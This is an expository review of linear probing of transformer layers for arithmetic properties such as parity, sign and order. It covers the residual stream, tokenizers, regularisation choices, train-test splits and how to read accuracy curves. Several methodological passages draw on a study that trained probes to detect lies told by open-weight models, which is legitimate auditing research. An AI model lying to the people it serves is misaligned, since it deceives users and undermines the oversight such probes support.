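# Linear probing of transformer layers for parity, sign, order and operator type

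## Layers, hidden states and what a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal states of a neural network, which itself stays frozen. It tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in those states is enough to predict a chosen property of the input. Researchers have used probes to look for parts of speech, sentiment and many other properties inside language models. Arithmetic is convenient for probing because it is easy to generate thousands of examples and compute the correct label for each. Studies of arithmetic often probe for four properties: whether a number is even or odd (parity), whether a number or result is negative (sign), which of two numbers is larger (order), and which operation a problem calls for (operator type).

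Fitting a probe requires access to a model's internal states, which companies do not give outsiders for their strongest models. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, could prompt OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but not probe it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and many of these have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

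### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. For example, one common type of tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, a Meta model used in many arithmetic studies, the list has 4,096 entries.

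The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer has an attention part, which lets the vector at one token take in information from the vectors at earlier tokens. It also has a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which applies the same nonlinear function to every token separately. Both parts add an update to the vector they receive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with a classical feed-forward network, where each layer's output replaces the previous one.

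Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step like this (leaving out some rescaling of the vectors):

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, h(0) is the embedding, and the other two terms are what the attention part and the MLP of layer ℓ add. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a running sum:

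h(ℓ) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The vector h(ℓ) at one token is the *hidden state* of that token after layer ℓ, and the running sum is the *residual stream*. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so for any fixed set of weights, the score after layer ℓ is the embedding's contribution plus one contribution from each attention part and each MLP so far.

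### A probe on one prompt

Suppose we want to probe whether the answer to "52 - 71 =" is negative. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the prompt into five tokens: "52", a minus sign with the space before it, a lone space, "71", and an equals sign with the space before it. We run the prompt through the model and save the hidden state at the last token after each of the 32 layers, which gives 32 vectors, all labeled "negative". We do the same for a few thousand other subtractions, half of them with negative results, and set some of the prompts aside.

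Each layer gets its own linear probe, a classifier with one weight for every entry of the hidden state plus a constant, or 4,097 numbers in all for Llama-3-8B. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds the products and the constant, and predicts "negative" if the total is above zero. Researchers usually fit these numbers using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Testing the probes on the prompts set aside earlier gives a held-out accuracy for each of the 32 layers, and the main result of this kind of study is the curve of accuracy against layer number. Guessing gives 50% here. A property is *decodable* at a layer if a linear probe predicts it on held-out examples clearly better than chance and the study's stated baselines.

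Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, measured probe accuracy layer by layer for addition in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. One probe had to pick the exact sum from ten consecutive candidates, such as 500 to 509, so guessing would give 10%. Accuracy stayed near 10% up to layer 8, rose slowly, then rose sharply around layer 16 and stayed close to 100% from layer 19 on. Because the candidates differ only in their last digit, a rough estimate of the sum would not have helped.

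In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to the final layer only, to predict the sign of a subtraction's result. Accuracy was 100% in Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3-8B and above 99% in Llama-3.1-8B. The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the main dataset for Gemma and Qwen has only 90 different subtractions, all of single-digit numbers, in five wordings, though the team reports the same trend for longer numbers. The models' written answers were less accurate. When the answer was negative, Qwen3-8B, before any instruction training, gave it correctly about 4% of the time, or about 37% ignoring missing minus signs.

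A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can read a property from the hidden state, but the model may not use that property. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### The four properties, written and computed

Each property can belong to something in the prompt or to something the model has to work out, and the two cases place very different demands on the model.

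| Property | Written in the prompt | Computed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 71 is odd | 52 + 71 is odd |
| Sign | −19 is negative | 52 − 71 is negative |
| Order | 52 is smaller than 71 | 52 + 30 is larger than 71 |
| Operator type | the minus sign in "52 - 71 =" | "She had 52 and gave away 30. How many are left?" |

The parity of an integer n is its remainder after division by 2. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) probed the parity of written numbers with a logistic regression on the embedding of each number token from 0 to 999, before any layer had processed it. In mathematics, parity can also describe a permutation, meaning whether an even or an odd number of swaps produces it, and some experiments on small networks use the word in that sense.

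"Order" here means which of two numbers is larger, not operator precedence (the sequence in which operations apply). Yuchi and colleagues used prompts such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and fitted a classifier to predict whether the first number exceeds the second.

For a single subtraction a − b, sign and order are the same label, because the result is negative exactly when a is smaller than b. A probe that predicts the sign perfectly may therefore be detecting a comparison of the two numbers, even if the network never subtracts them. The two labels can differ in longer expressions, such as 52 − 71 + 30, which is positive although 52 is smaller than 71.

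Operator type refers to whether an expression or reasoning step uses addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. In symbolic arithmetic the operator is a character in the prompt, so a probe that decodes it at the last token only shows that attention has carried it there. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) presents equivalent problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and the word problems may not contain a symbol for the operation.

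When a probe is trained to predict a computed result, its label can come from the model's answer or from the correct one. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted separate probes for the two written numbers in an addition and for the outcome, and they labelled the outcome with the model's own answer, right or wrong. Jobanputra's team used the correct sign. If a model answers "52 - 71 =" with "19", the first method labels the hidden state positive and the second labels it negative, so the two can give quite different accuracies for the same model.

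### Why the token position matters

Each layer has one hidden state per token, and these states hold different information. In the models discussed here, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "52 - 71 =" the hidden state at "52" contains no information about 71 at any layer. A sign probe at that token would still beat 50% by using the first number alone, because a smaller first number makes a negative result more likely. If both numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 999, guessing "negative" whenever the first number is below 500 is right about 75% of the time.

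The last token of the prompt is the usual place to probe a computed result, since the model predicts the next token from its hidden state. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) worked out when information from the other tokens has to reach the last token. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers and replaced each hidden state in the early layers with an average over other prompts that had the same token in the same position. This removed what the hidden state had absorbed about the other numbers in the prompt. The model kept answering correctly until the replacement reached about the middle of the network, then its accuracy collapsed. After the replaced layers, the last token needed to attend to the others in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from 0). With both restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. The timing fits well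 with the sharp rise around layer 16 in Yan's curves for a sibling model.

However, information can appear earlier than the model needs it, and at more positions. Zhu and colleagues probed LLaMA-2-7B at every token of an addition question and could recover the value of a written number at any position after it, though less accurately at the question's last token. So there is no single natural place to probe for a written number. A probe at the number's last token tests how the model represents the number, while a probe at the end of the prompt also depends on what attention has passed along.

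### How tokenizers split numbers

A number may be one token or several, depending on the tokenizer. PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer*, which handles text for Llama 3, splits any run of digits into pieces of one to three digits, so every integer from 0 to 999 is a single token and longer numbers need more. *IGC* (2025) describes Llama 3.1 8B as splitting numbers from left to right, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Parity then depends only on the last token, while a leading "123" stands for 123 thousand in a six-digit number and 1.23 million in a seven-digit one. The tokenizer in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) groups digits from the right instead (1, 234, 567), which gives each three-digit token a fixed place value.

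Other families go digit by digit. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) puts Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen in this group, and the newer Llama and open GPT models among those with tokens of up to three digits. The supplement to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists how many tokens some small numbers take:

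| Number | Llama-3 | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 99 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The extra token for Mistral and Phi is a leading space. Llama 3 is popular in arithmetic studies largely because it uses one token per number, so each number has one hidden state. But a finding about Llama 3 may be due to its tokenizer.

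*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports probes for each digit of a three-digit sum, fitted to the hidden state from which the model begins its answer. In Llama-3, all three digits were decodable with high accuracy, as expected, since the model has to produce them together as one token. In Gemma and Mistral, which write one digit at a time, only the leading digit was decodable with high accuracy, and accuracy on the last digit stayed below 0.24 in every layer. This leaves it unclear whether the hidden state encodes the sum's parity, because guessing among ten digits gives 0.10 and a state that revealed only whether the last digit was even or odd would give 0.20.

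### Where the method comes from

The earliest studies of this kind, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues in 2015, fitted classifiers to fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Layer-by-layer probing began in image recognition with Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which trained a linear classifier on each of many layers of an image network without letting the probes' training change the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block, with an improvement at nearly every block.

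The two authors noted that rising accuracy looks odd at first, because processing cannot add information about the input. They explained that depth changes the form of the information and makes it easier for a linear classifier to pick up. In a transformer, accuracy can also rise because attention brings information from other tokens into the hidden state at one token. We cannot tell from the accuracy curve alone which of the two has happened.

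Belinkov's critical survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the general method, which uses an original model, its representation at some layer, a second classifier that maps this representation to a property, and a labelled dataset for that classifier. The score depends on all of these and on the data that trained the original model. A result such as "parity is 95% decodable at layer 10" therefore applies to one model, one kind of probe and one set of numbers. A low score is also weak evidence that the property is absent, since the property may be there in a form that no weighted sum picks out. Belinkov adds that the researcher has to choose the property in advance, so a study that probes only for parity will not show whether the hidden state holds the whole last digit.

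## Fitting the probe: logistic regression and its regularisation

A linear probe for one layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,097 parameters, and some studies fit them with fewer than 200 labelled prompts. How researchers fit the probe can change the accuracy curve, even though the language model stays the same.

### The logistic model and its penalty

For a property with two values, such as sign, logistic regression converts the probe's weighted sum into a probability. Write h for the hidden state, w for the weights and b for the constant:

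z = w·h + b

P(negative) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe's threshold is a score z of 0, which gives a probability of 50%. A score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%.

The loss on one training example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. For a subtraction with a negative result, a score of 2 costs 0.13 and a score of −2 costs 2.13. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

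½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses on all training examples)

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the term containing it is the L2 penalty. The researcher sets C, the inverse regularisation strength. A small C penalises large weights heavily relative to mistakes on the training data, so the weights stay close to zero. A large C lets the probe follow the training data closely. The penalty usually excludes the constant b. Yuchi and colleagues use this objective to predict which of two numbers is larger, writing γ for C and setting it to 1.

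The objective sums the losses instead of averaging them, so the same C gives a weaker penalty on a larger dataset. The penalty's strength relative to the average loss depends on the product of C and the number of training examples. Yuchi and colleagues set C to 1 and had 8,000 examples. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, also set C to 1, for probes that predict carries and answer digits in additions by Olmo-3 7B. Dalton had only 125 to 192 training problems, so the penalty was roughly 40 to 60 times stronger relative to the average loss than in Yuchi and colleagues' probes.

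Operator type has four values, so it needs the multinomial version. The probe gets a separate set of weights and a constant for each class, computes a score for each class, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3) + e^(z_4))

The probe predicts the class with the highest score. In Llama-3-8B it has 16,388 parameters per layer, and the penalty covers all the weights. The multinomial formula also works for two classes, but at the same C its penalty is half that of the binary formula, because the fit can split the weights evenly between the two classes. It is worth checking which formula was used before comparing probes from different software.

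### Why the probe is linear

A flexible classifier might calculate the property itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state at the end of "52 + 71 =" held only the parity of 52 and the parity of 71, in two separate directions. The sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is odd. No weighted sum of two yes/no values gets all four cases right, but an MLP with a few hidden units does. If an MLP probe succeeded, we would not know whether the language model had worked out the parity of the sum. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum removes this worry for parity but not for sign. If the hidden state holds a and b in two directions, a linear probe can calculate b − a, which is positive exactly when a − b is negative.

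Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether their probes were doing the arithmetic themselves. They gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as "327+471=" and trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign. In late layers, an MLP predicted the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy. At layer 5, MLPs read the six digits of the two written numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes had been adding the numbers, they should have predicted the sum at layer 5 too, but accuracy on the sum was high only in deeper layers.

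This is decent evidence, but there were only 560 training problems, and learning to add with carries from so few examples is hard even for a network given all the digits. A probe trained on far more data might have learned to add.

Larger probes are also often no more accurate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies told by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest reply. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer available, logistic regression scored 0.971 to 0.997 across the four models, and the best MLP scored 0.964 to 0.996.

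Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared classifiers on the last layer of a transformer for tables. A linear classifier averaged 72% over ten datasets, while MLPs with one to four hidden layers averaged between 59% and 70%. The comparison used one random seed, so the gap between 72% and 70% may be noise, but the results show that extra capacity can hurt when examples are scarce.

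### Linear regression, circular probes and MLPs

Some targets are quantities. To predict the size of a number, Yuchi and colleagues use ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum directly to log₂ of the number by minimising

(sum of squared errors) + λ‖w‖²

They set λ to 1. Here a larger λ means a stronger penalty, the opposite of C. One could compare two such predictions to decide which number is larger, but their errors make this no better than guessing when the numbers are within about 15% of each other. A logistic probe trained on the comparison itself does better, and much better for four of the seven models, so it makes sense to train on order when that is the property of interest.

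Sun and colleagues compared four kinds of probe for predicting a digit from a hidden state h. Their linear regression rounds w·h + b to the nearest whole number, while their multinomial logistic probe picks the digit with the highest score. The MLP has one hidden layer of 512 units. The circular probe uses two sets of weights to map the hidden state to a point on a plane, then converts the point's angle into a digit, where a full turn equals 10. The team tried it because plots of late-layer hidden states showed the digits arranged in a circle.

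All four probes predict the first digit of the model's own answer. The last column of the table shows results for probes trained on plain additions and tested on the model's free-text solutions to word problems, at the best-performing layer.

| Probe | Plain additions, last layers | Free-text solutions, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | low at every layer | 3% |
| Multinomial logistic | about 92% | 87% |
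| MLP | about 92% | 85% |
| Circular | about 92% | 66% |

On plain additions, the circular probe performs as well as the logistic probe while using a fifth of the weights, but it transfers less well. The MLP performs no better than the logistic probe.

A circular arrangement of digits helps explain why linear regression fails. If the ten digits sit evenly around a circle, the best linear fit predicts 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 7.1 for both 6 and 8. A multinomial probe gets all ten right because each digit can have its own weights, pointing towards its place on the circle. This may not be the whole explanation, because the sums in this experiment ran from 200 to 999 and so never began with 0 or 1. The regression's prediction also has to fall within half a unit of the right digit, whereas a classifier only has to rank that digit highest.

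Sun and colleagues report that their linear regression, which they call "the linear probe", performs poorly. Their logistic probe is also linear and succeeds, so the digit is linearly decodable.

### Why regularisation is necessary

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) probed Llama-3.3-70B for whether it was about to answer a request or ask a clarifying question. The study used 100 prompts, and each hidden state had 8,192 entries. With far more entries than prompts, a probe can fit the training data perfectly whether or not the hidden states contain any signal.

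If each prompt is given a random label of +1 or −1, finding weights that satisfy w·h + b = label for every prompt means solving 100 equations in 8,193 unknowns. Unless the hidden states are affinely dependent, this system has a solution for every possible set of labels. The probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on random labels, so high training accuracy alone is not evidence that the hidden states encode the property being probed.

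Collecting more data solves this more slowly than one might expect. In Llama-3-8B, the argument covers up to 4,097 examples. Beyond that, a standard counting result in geometry shows that random labels are still more likely than not to be separable until the number of examples reaches twice the number of fitted parameters, or 8,194. With the 8,000 examples Yuchi and colleagues used, the probability is about 98%. This assumes that the points have no special alignment. Real hidden states often come from one prompt template and may lie close to a much smaller set of directions, in which case separating random labels would take very large weights. The problem does not affect their reported accuracies of 93.5% to 98.9%, which come from held-out examples.

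Unpenalised logistic regression also has no finite best fit when the training data are separable. Suppose some w and b classify every training example correctly, and one example has a score of 1 in the correct direction. Its loss is 0.31. Doubling w and b raises the score to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, and multiplying the original values by ten lowers the loss to 0.00005. Scaling up w and b lowers the loss on every other example too, so any finite weights can be improved. In practice, the probe depends on where the solver stops.

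The penalty stops the weights from growing without limit. Doubling the weights quadruples ‖w‖², while the loss cannot fall below zero, so at some point further growth raises the penalty more than it lowers the loss. The penalised objective has exactly one minimum, and any solver that runs to convergence will find the same probe. Biloš and colleagues used L-BFGS, a common solver that estimates the curvature of the objective from its recent steps, and raised its limit to 2,000 iterations to make sure it converged. Sun and colleagues instead trained for 10,000 passes over the data with Adam, a gradient method common in deep learning. They mention a penalty for the linear regression but none for the logistic probe. If they used none, the number of passes helps to determine how large the weights become.

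Early stopping is another form of regularisation, in which the weights start small and training ends once the loss on a separate validation set stops improving. Goyal and colleagues used it for their MLPs, ending a run after 30 passes without improvement. An MLP's loss does not have a single minimum, so the result depends on the random starting weights. On identical data, different starts typically changed the AUROC by about 0.008, and in the least stable case, a very small MLP, the standard deviation was 0.131. Their logistic regression gave the same result every time.

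### How the size of the hidden states changes the penalty

The penalty applies to the weights, and the weights a probe needs depend on the size of its inputs. Suppose we multiply every hidden state at a layer by a number s. A probe with weights w/s on the enlarged states gives exactly the same scores as a probe with weights w on the originals, because (w/s)·(sh) = w·h. The predictions and the losses are the same, but the penalty is smaller:

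½‖w‖²/s² + C × (sum of losses)

Multiplying the whole expression by s² does not move its minimum:

½‖w‖² + s²C × (sum of losses)

Using C on states that are s times larger is equivalent to using s²C on the original states. If hidden states at layer 25 were ten times as large as at layer 2, then setting C = 1 at both layers would penalise the layer 25 probe a hundred times less than the layer 2 probe.

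The residual stream is a running sum, and its size can change from layer to layer. If it does, using the same C on raw hidden states penalises the probe differently at each layer, which can change how accuracy varies with depth. If the states grow with depth, early layers get the stronger penalty. That lowers their accuracy if the probe needs large weights to pick up the property, and raises it if the probe was overfitting. Yuchi and colleagues apply γ = 1 at every layer and mention no rescaling. Their order probes do better in later layers, but we cannot tell whether the penalty contributes to this without knowing how large the hidden states are at each layer.

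The same applies to single entries of the hidden state. An entry that varies a lot can influence the score through a small weight, so the penalty favours it over an equally informative entry that varies less.

### Standardisation

Most of this goes away if we standardise the hidden states. For each layer and each entry, we compute the mean and standard deviation over the training examples, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Multiplying all the hidden states by s also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by s, so s cancels out. The average squared length of a standardised state equals its number of entries, which is the same at every layer of a model but differs between models. A state has 8,192 entries in Llama-3.3-70B and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, so its average squared length is twice as large in the 70B model, and the same C is not quite the same penalty in both.

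The mean and standard deviation used for standardising should come from the training examples only. Otherwise, information about the test examples leaks into the fit, and with a hundred examples the leak may be noticeable. Goyal and colleagues use only the training examples, as does Dalton.

Standardisation amplifies entries that hardly vary and may be mostly noise. To limit this, Goyal and colleagues set a minimum standard deviation of 0.000001 and clip standardised values at ±5. Dividing each layer by a single number, such as its average length, would avoid the problem and still remove the effect of s, but it would not remove the differences between entries.

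The choice of statistics can also matter when testing a probe on a new kind of data. Goyal and colleagues scored their probes on types of lie absent from training, using both the original means and standard deviations and values recomputed on the new data. On average the AUROC differed by at most about 0.04, but for one model it differed by 0.11. Someone who trains a sign probe on two-digit subtractions and tests it on four-digit ones faces the same choice.

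### How studies choose C

Dalton fixed C at 1 before looking at any results and reported every layer, which rules out tuning on the test data. Fixing C also saved compute. Dalton fitted 7,744 classifiers, one for each combination of model version, layer, token position, digit column and target, and trying five values of C with five-fold cross-validation would have required another 193,600 fits.

However, the fixed value may be a poor one. The probes for the digits of the answer scored between 19% and 23%, below the 25% from always guessing the most common digit. This may be partly because Dalton weighted the classes equally, which stops a probe from favouring common digits. The model was also either about to write out its reasoning or two-thirds of the way through it, so it may not have worked out the digit yet. But there were at most 192 training problems for ten classes, and only 17 of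 the 125 that remained for the final model had six digits, so we cannot tell whether the digit is absent or the probe was badly fitted.

Researchers can choose C by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the training set into five parts, fit the probe on four, compute the loss on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been left out once. Goyal and colleagues did this for five values of C from 0.001 to 10, chose the value with the lowest average loss, refitted on all the training data and scored the test set once. With 3,000 transcripts, they chose 0.01 or 0.1 whenever the inputs included hidden states, a penalty 10 to 100 times stronger than at C = 1.

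C = 1 is not necessarily too weak everywhere. The product of C and the number of examples was between 30 and 300 for Goyal and colleagues and between 125 and 192 for Dalton, so their regularisation was about equally strict after accounting for the amount of data. This comparison is rough because the inputs and targets differ. The product was much higher for Yuchi and colleagues, at 8,000, but they used raw hidden states, so it is not directly comparable.

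With 100 examples, even the choice of C can overfit, so Jalal-Kamali used nested cross-validation. The outer loop holds out 20 of the 100 prompts at a time. A second cross-validation within the other 80 selects C before the probe predicts the 20. No prompt therefore affects the weights or the value of C in the probe that predicts it.

Jalal-Kamali also shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and reran the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, to see what scores it produces when there is nothing to find. With the real labels, accuracy peaked at 87%, averaged over the two classes so that chance is 50%. From layer 16 on, the real labels beat all 200 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest that 200 shuffles can produce. This makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not show where the signal comes from. The same probe reached 72% on a 1-billion-parameter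 model that had not written any of the responses, presumably because some prompts were more ambiguous than others.

| Study | Training examples | Standardised | How C was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuchi and colleagues | 8,000 | not mentioned | fixed at 1 |
| Dalton | 125 to 192 | yes | fixed at 1 |
| Goyal and colleagues | up to 3,000 | yes | cross-validation, 0.001 to 10 |
| Jalal-Kamali | 80 per fold | not mentioned | nested cross-validation |

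### Does C change the shape of the curve?

Biloš and colleagues tested the effect of C on TabPFNv2, a transformer that reads a table in which some rows have labels and predicts the labels of the rest. With C = 1, a linear probe's accuracy stays low for most of the network and then jumps between layers 8 and 9. They refitted the probes with C at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, using 45 datasets and five random seeds. The jump appeared every time, and its size ranged only from 0.291 to 0.321. Since multiplying C by s² is equivalent to multiplying the hidden states by s, the test suggests that the jump would remain if the hidden states were up to ten times larger or smaller.

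Smaller features of the curve depended more on C. Lowering C from 1 to 0.01 raised accuracy by 5 points on the input and 4 points at layer 3, but by less than half a point at layer 8. As a result, layer 3 scored 3 points below layer 8 at C = 1 but above it at C = 0.01. The strongest penalty gave the best accuracy at 12 of the 13 positions, so an even smaller C might have done better.

TabPFNv2, which is not a language model, has vectors with 192 entries instead of several thousand. Random labels are much harder to separate in 192 dimensions, so C probably matters less for TabPFNv2 than in a typical study of arithmetic. Yuchi and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and Dalton each report only one penalty setting. For parity, sign, order and operator type, I would trust a jump of 30 points in a published curve, but not a difference of 3 or 4 points between early layers.

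### Keeping the same numbers out of training and test

Held-out accuracy is informative only if the probe cannot succeed by memorising. Llama 3, for example, represents each integer from 0 to 999 as one token, so before the first layer the vector for "71" is the same in every prompt. If we probe for parity and split the prompts at random, nearly every number will appear in both the training set and the test set. There are 1,000 vectors with 4,096 entries each, so a weakly penalised probe can learn any labelling of them and repeat it on the test prompts. It would score close to 100% even if the embeddings contained no information about parity.

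The overlap is less obvious for pairs of numbers. The integer version of Yuchi and colleagues' dataset has 1,400 pairs of two-digit numbers. Only 90 two-digit integers exist, so each one appears about 31 times on average, and the training and test sets almost certainly share them. Repeats are rare among the eight- and nine-digit numbers. Dalton keeps training and test problems separate, but two different problems can still contain the same number. None of the arithmetic studies in this section describes a split by operand (the numbers in the calculation).

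In the closest example, from lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used data with 6 to 12 transcripts about each factual statement. They put all the transcripts about one statement on the same side of the split and grouped the cross-validation folds the same way.

To do the same for arithmetic, we can split the numbers before writing any problems. If 800 of the integers from 0 to 999 go into a training pool and 200 into a test pool, there are 640,000 ordered pairs for training and 40,000 for testing. We discard the 320,000 pairs with one number from each pool. For parity, both pools should contain every last digit. For operator type, it helps to use each pair of numbers with all four operations, so that the probe cannot infer the operation from the size of the numbers.

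### A recipe for one property

The steps below probe Llama-3-8B for the sign of a subtraction such as "52 - 71 =".

1. Decide on the label and the token. Here the label is the sign of the correct result, and the probe reads the last token of the prompt.
2. Divide the integers from 0 to 999 at random into pools of 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Ordinary cross-validation is awkward here because each problem contains two numbers, which could belong to different folds.
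3. Write 6,000 training problems, 1,000 validation problems and 1,600 test problems, using only numbers from the matching pool. Make half the results negative and leave out pairs of equal numbers. If there are several wordings of a problem, keep them together.
4. Save the last token's hidden state after every layer, along with its embedding. The 32 layers take about 4.5 GB at 32-bit precision.
5. Standardise each layer with the means and standard deviations of the training problems, and set a minimum standard deviation. The embedding of the equals sign is identical in every prompt, so its standard deviation is zero. A probe on it should score exactly 50%, and any other score points to a bug.
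6. For each layer, fit a logistic regression at C = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and check that the solver converged.
7. Pick the C with the lowest validation loss at each layer. If it is the smallest or largest value tried, extend the range. Also keep the curves for each fixed C, because a feature that appears at only one value is probably due to the fit.
8. Score the test problems once, and report all the layers (picking the best one on the test set inflates its accuracy).
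9. Shuffle the training and validation labels and repeat steps 6 to 8. Accuracy should be close to 50%. Shuffling does not replace comparisons with untrained networks or raw inputs.
10. Repeat everything with new random pools. If 1,600 test problems were independent, an accuracy of 95% would be uncertain by about one point either way. They are not independent, since each test number appears in about 16 problems, and the spread between pools gives a more honest margin of error.

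## Reading accuracy across depth: onset, plateau, peak and decline

The peak of an accuracy curve, the layer with the highest accuracy, tends to be its least reliable feature, though researchers often use it to summarise the curve. The overall shape is more informative, but different causes can produce the same shape.

### Common shapes

Probe accuracy can follow different curves across the layers of a single model, depending on the property probed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports probes for five properties of questions and answers in Qwen3-1.7B. Probes for whether a question fell before the model's training cutoff were highly accurate from early layers on. Accuracy in separating refusals from wrong answers rose through the last layer, while accuracy in predicting whether the answer was correct peaked in the middle layers.

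If accuracy is high from the first layers, the property probably depends on individual tokens near the probe, like the operator in "52 - 71 =" when the probe is at the minus sign. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives an example from social bias, which certain words signal directly. On the harder of two datasets, probes worked best at layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and bias type, and they never worked best at the last layer.

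A flat accuracy curve does not show that the model computes the property early. In Olmo-3 7B, Dalton's probes for carries were about equally accurate at every layer. Two digits produce a carry when they add up to at least 10 (ignoring any carry from the column to the right). If the hidden state encodes the size of both digits, a linear probe can check this even if the model has not computed the carry.

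In Yan's addition curves for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy rises sharply around layer 16 and then stays near 100%. The rise can mean that attention has just brought in the numbers, that an MLP has just combined them, or both. Information stays in the residual stream unless a layer cancels it, so a long plateau is weak evidence that the later layers use the property.

Accuracy can also rise and then decline, and some curves have several peaks. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) tracked seven concepts, such as sentiment and negation, through 35 models. It measured the distance between the average hidden states of two classes, divided by the spread within the classes. For the order of events in time, this measure peaked at layers 4 and 12 of the 24 in Pythia-1.4B. There were 2.2 such peak regions on average per concept and model. However, the method counts quite small bumps, and the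 measure does not always rise and fall with probe accuracy.

### Why accuracy falls

A later layer may remove the information by adding an update that cancels it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the direction of each layer's update with that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. An update pointing against the stream suggests erasure. After the first few layers, updates mostly pointed against the stream until around the middle of the network, where they switched to reinforcing it. This measure is coarse because one update can erase one feature and write another.

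The information may also remain in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Suppose one direction of the hidden state holds the sign of the result and another holds the parity of the second number, each as +1 or −1. If a later layer replaced the sign with the product of the two, multiplying that product by the parity would recover the sign, but a linear probe would be at chance (assuming sign and parity are unrelated). Moving the sign to a new direction would not lower accuracy, because each layer has its own probe.

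Accuracy can also fall because unrelated content obscures the property. Suppose the sign shifts the hidden state by +1 or −1 along some direction, and unrelated content adds Gaussian variation along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe using that direction is right 98% of the time. If later layers raise the standard deviation to 1, accuracy falls to 84%, and at 2 it is 69%. The probe can subtract the unrelated content if other directions also encode it, but learning to do so takes more training examples.

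Different checks can help distinguish these causes. If an MLP probe succeeds where the linear probe fails, the property is probably encoded non-linearly. If accuracy recovers with more training examples, swamping is the likelier cause. If neither change restores accuracy, the model may have removed the information, although a failed probe cannot prove this.

### Why the peak layer is fragile

Suppose a sign probe gets 492 of 500 test problems right at layer 18 (98.4%) and 494 right at layer 24 (98.8%). The standard error of each accuracy is about half a point, so we cannot tell the layers apart. Because both probes are tested on the same problems, a better comparison looks only at the problems on which they disagree. If there are two, and the layer 24 probe gets both right, this is still weak evidence that layer 24 is better, because with two equally good probes, the same probe would be right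 on both problems half the time.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, ran into this problem when probing OLMo-3 7B for whether a sentence was morally loaded. Accuracy peaked at layer 19 partway through training and at layer 10 near the end. Many layers were close to 100% accuracy by then and the peak layer changed with the random seed, so he described the peak only as "mid-network".

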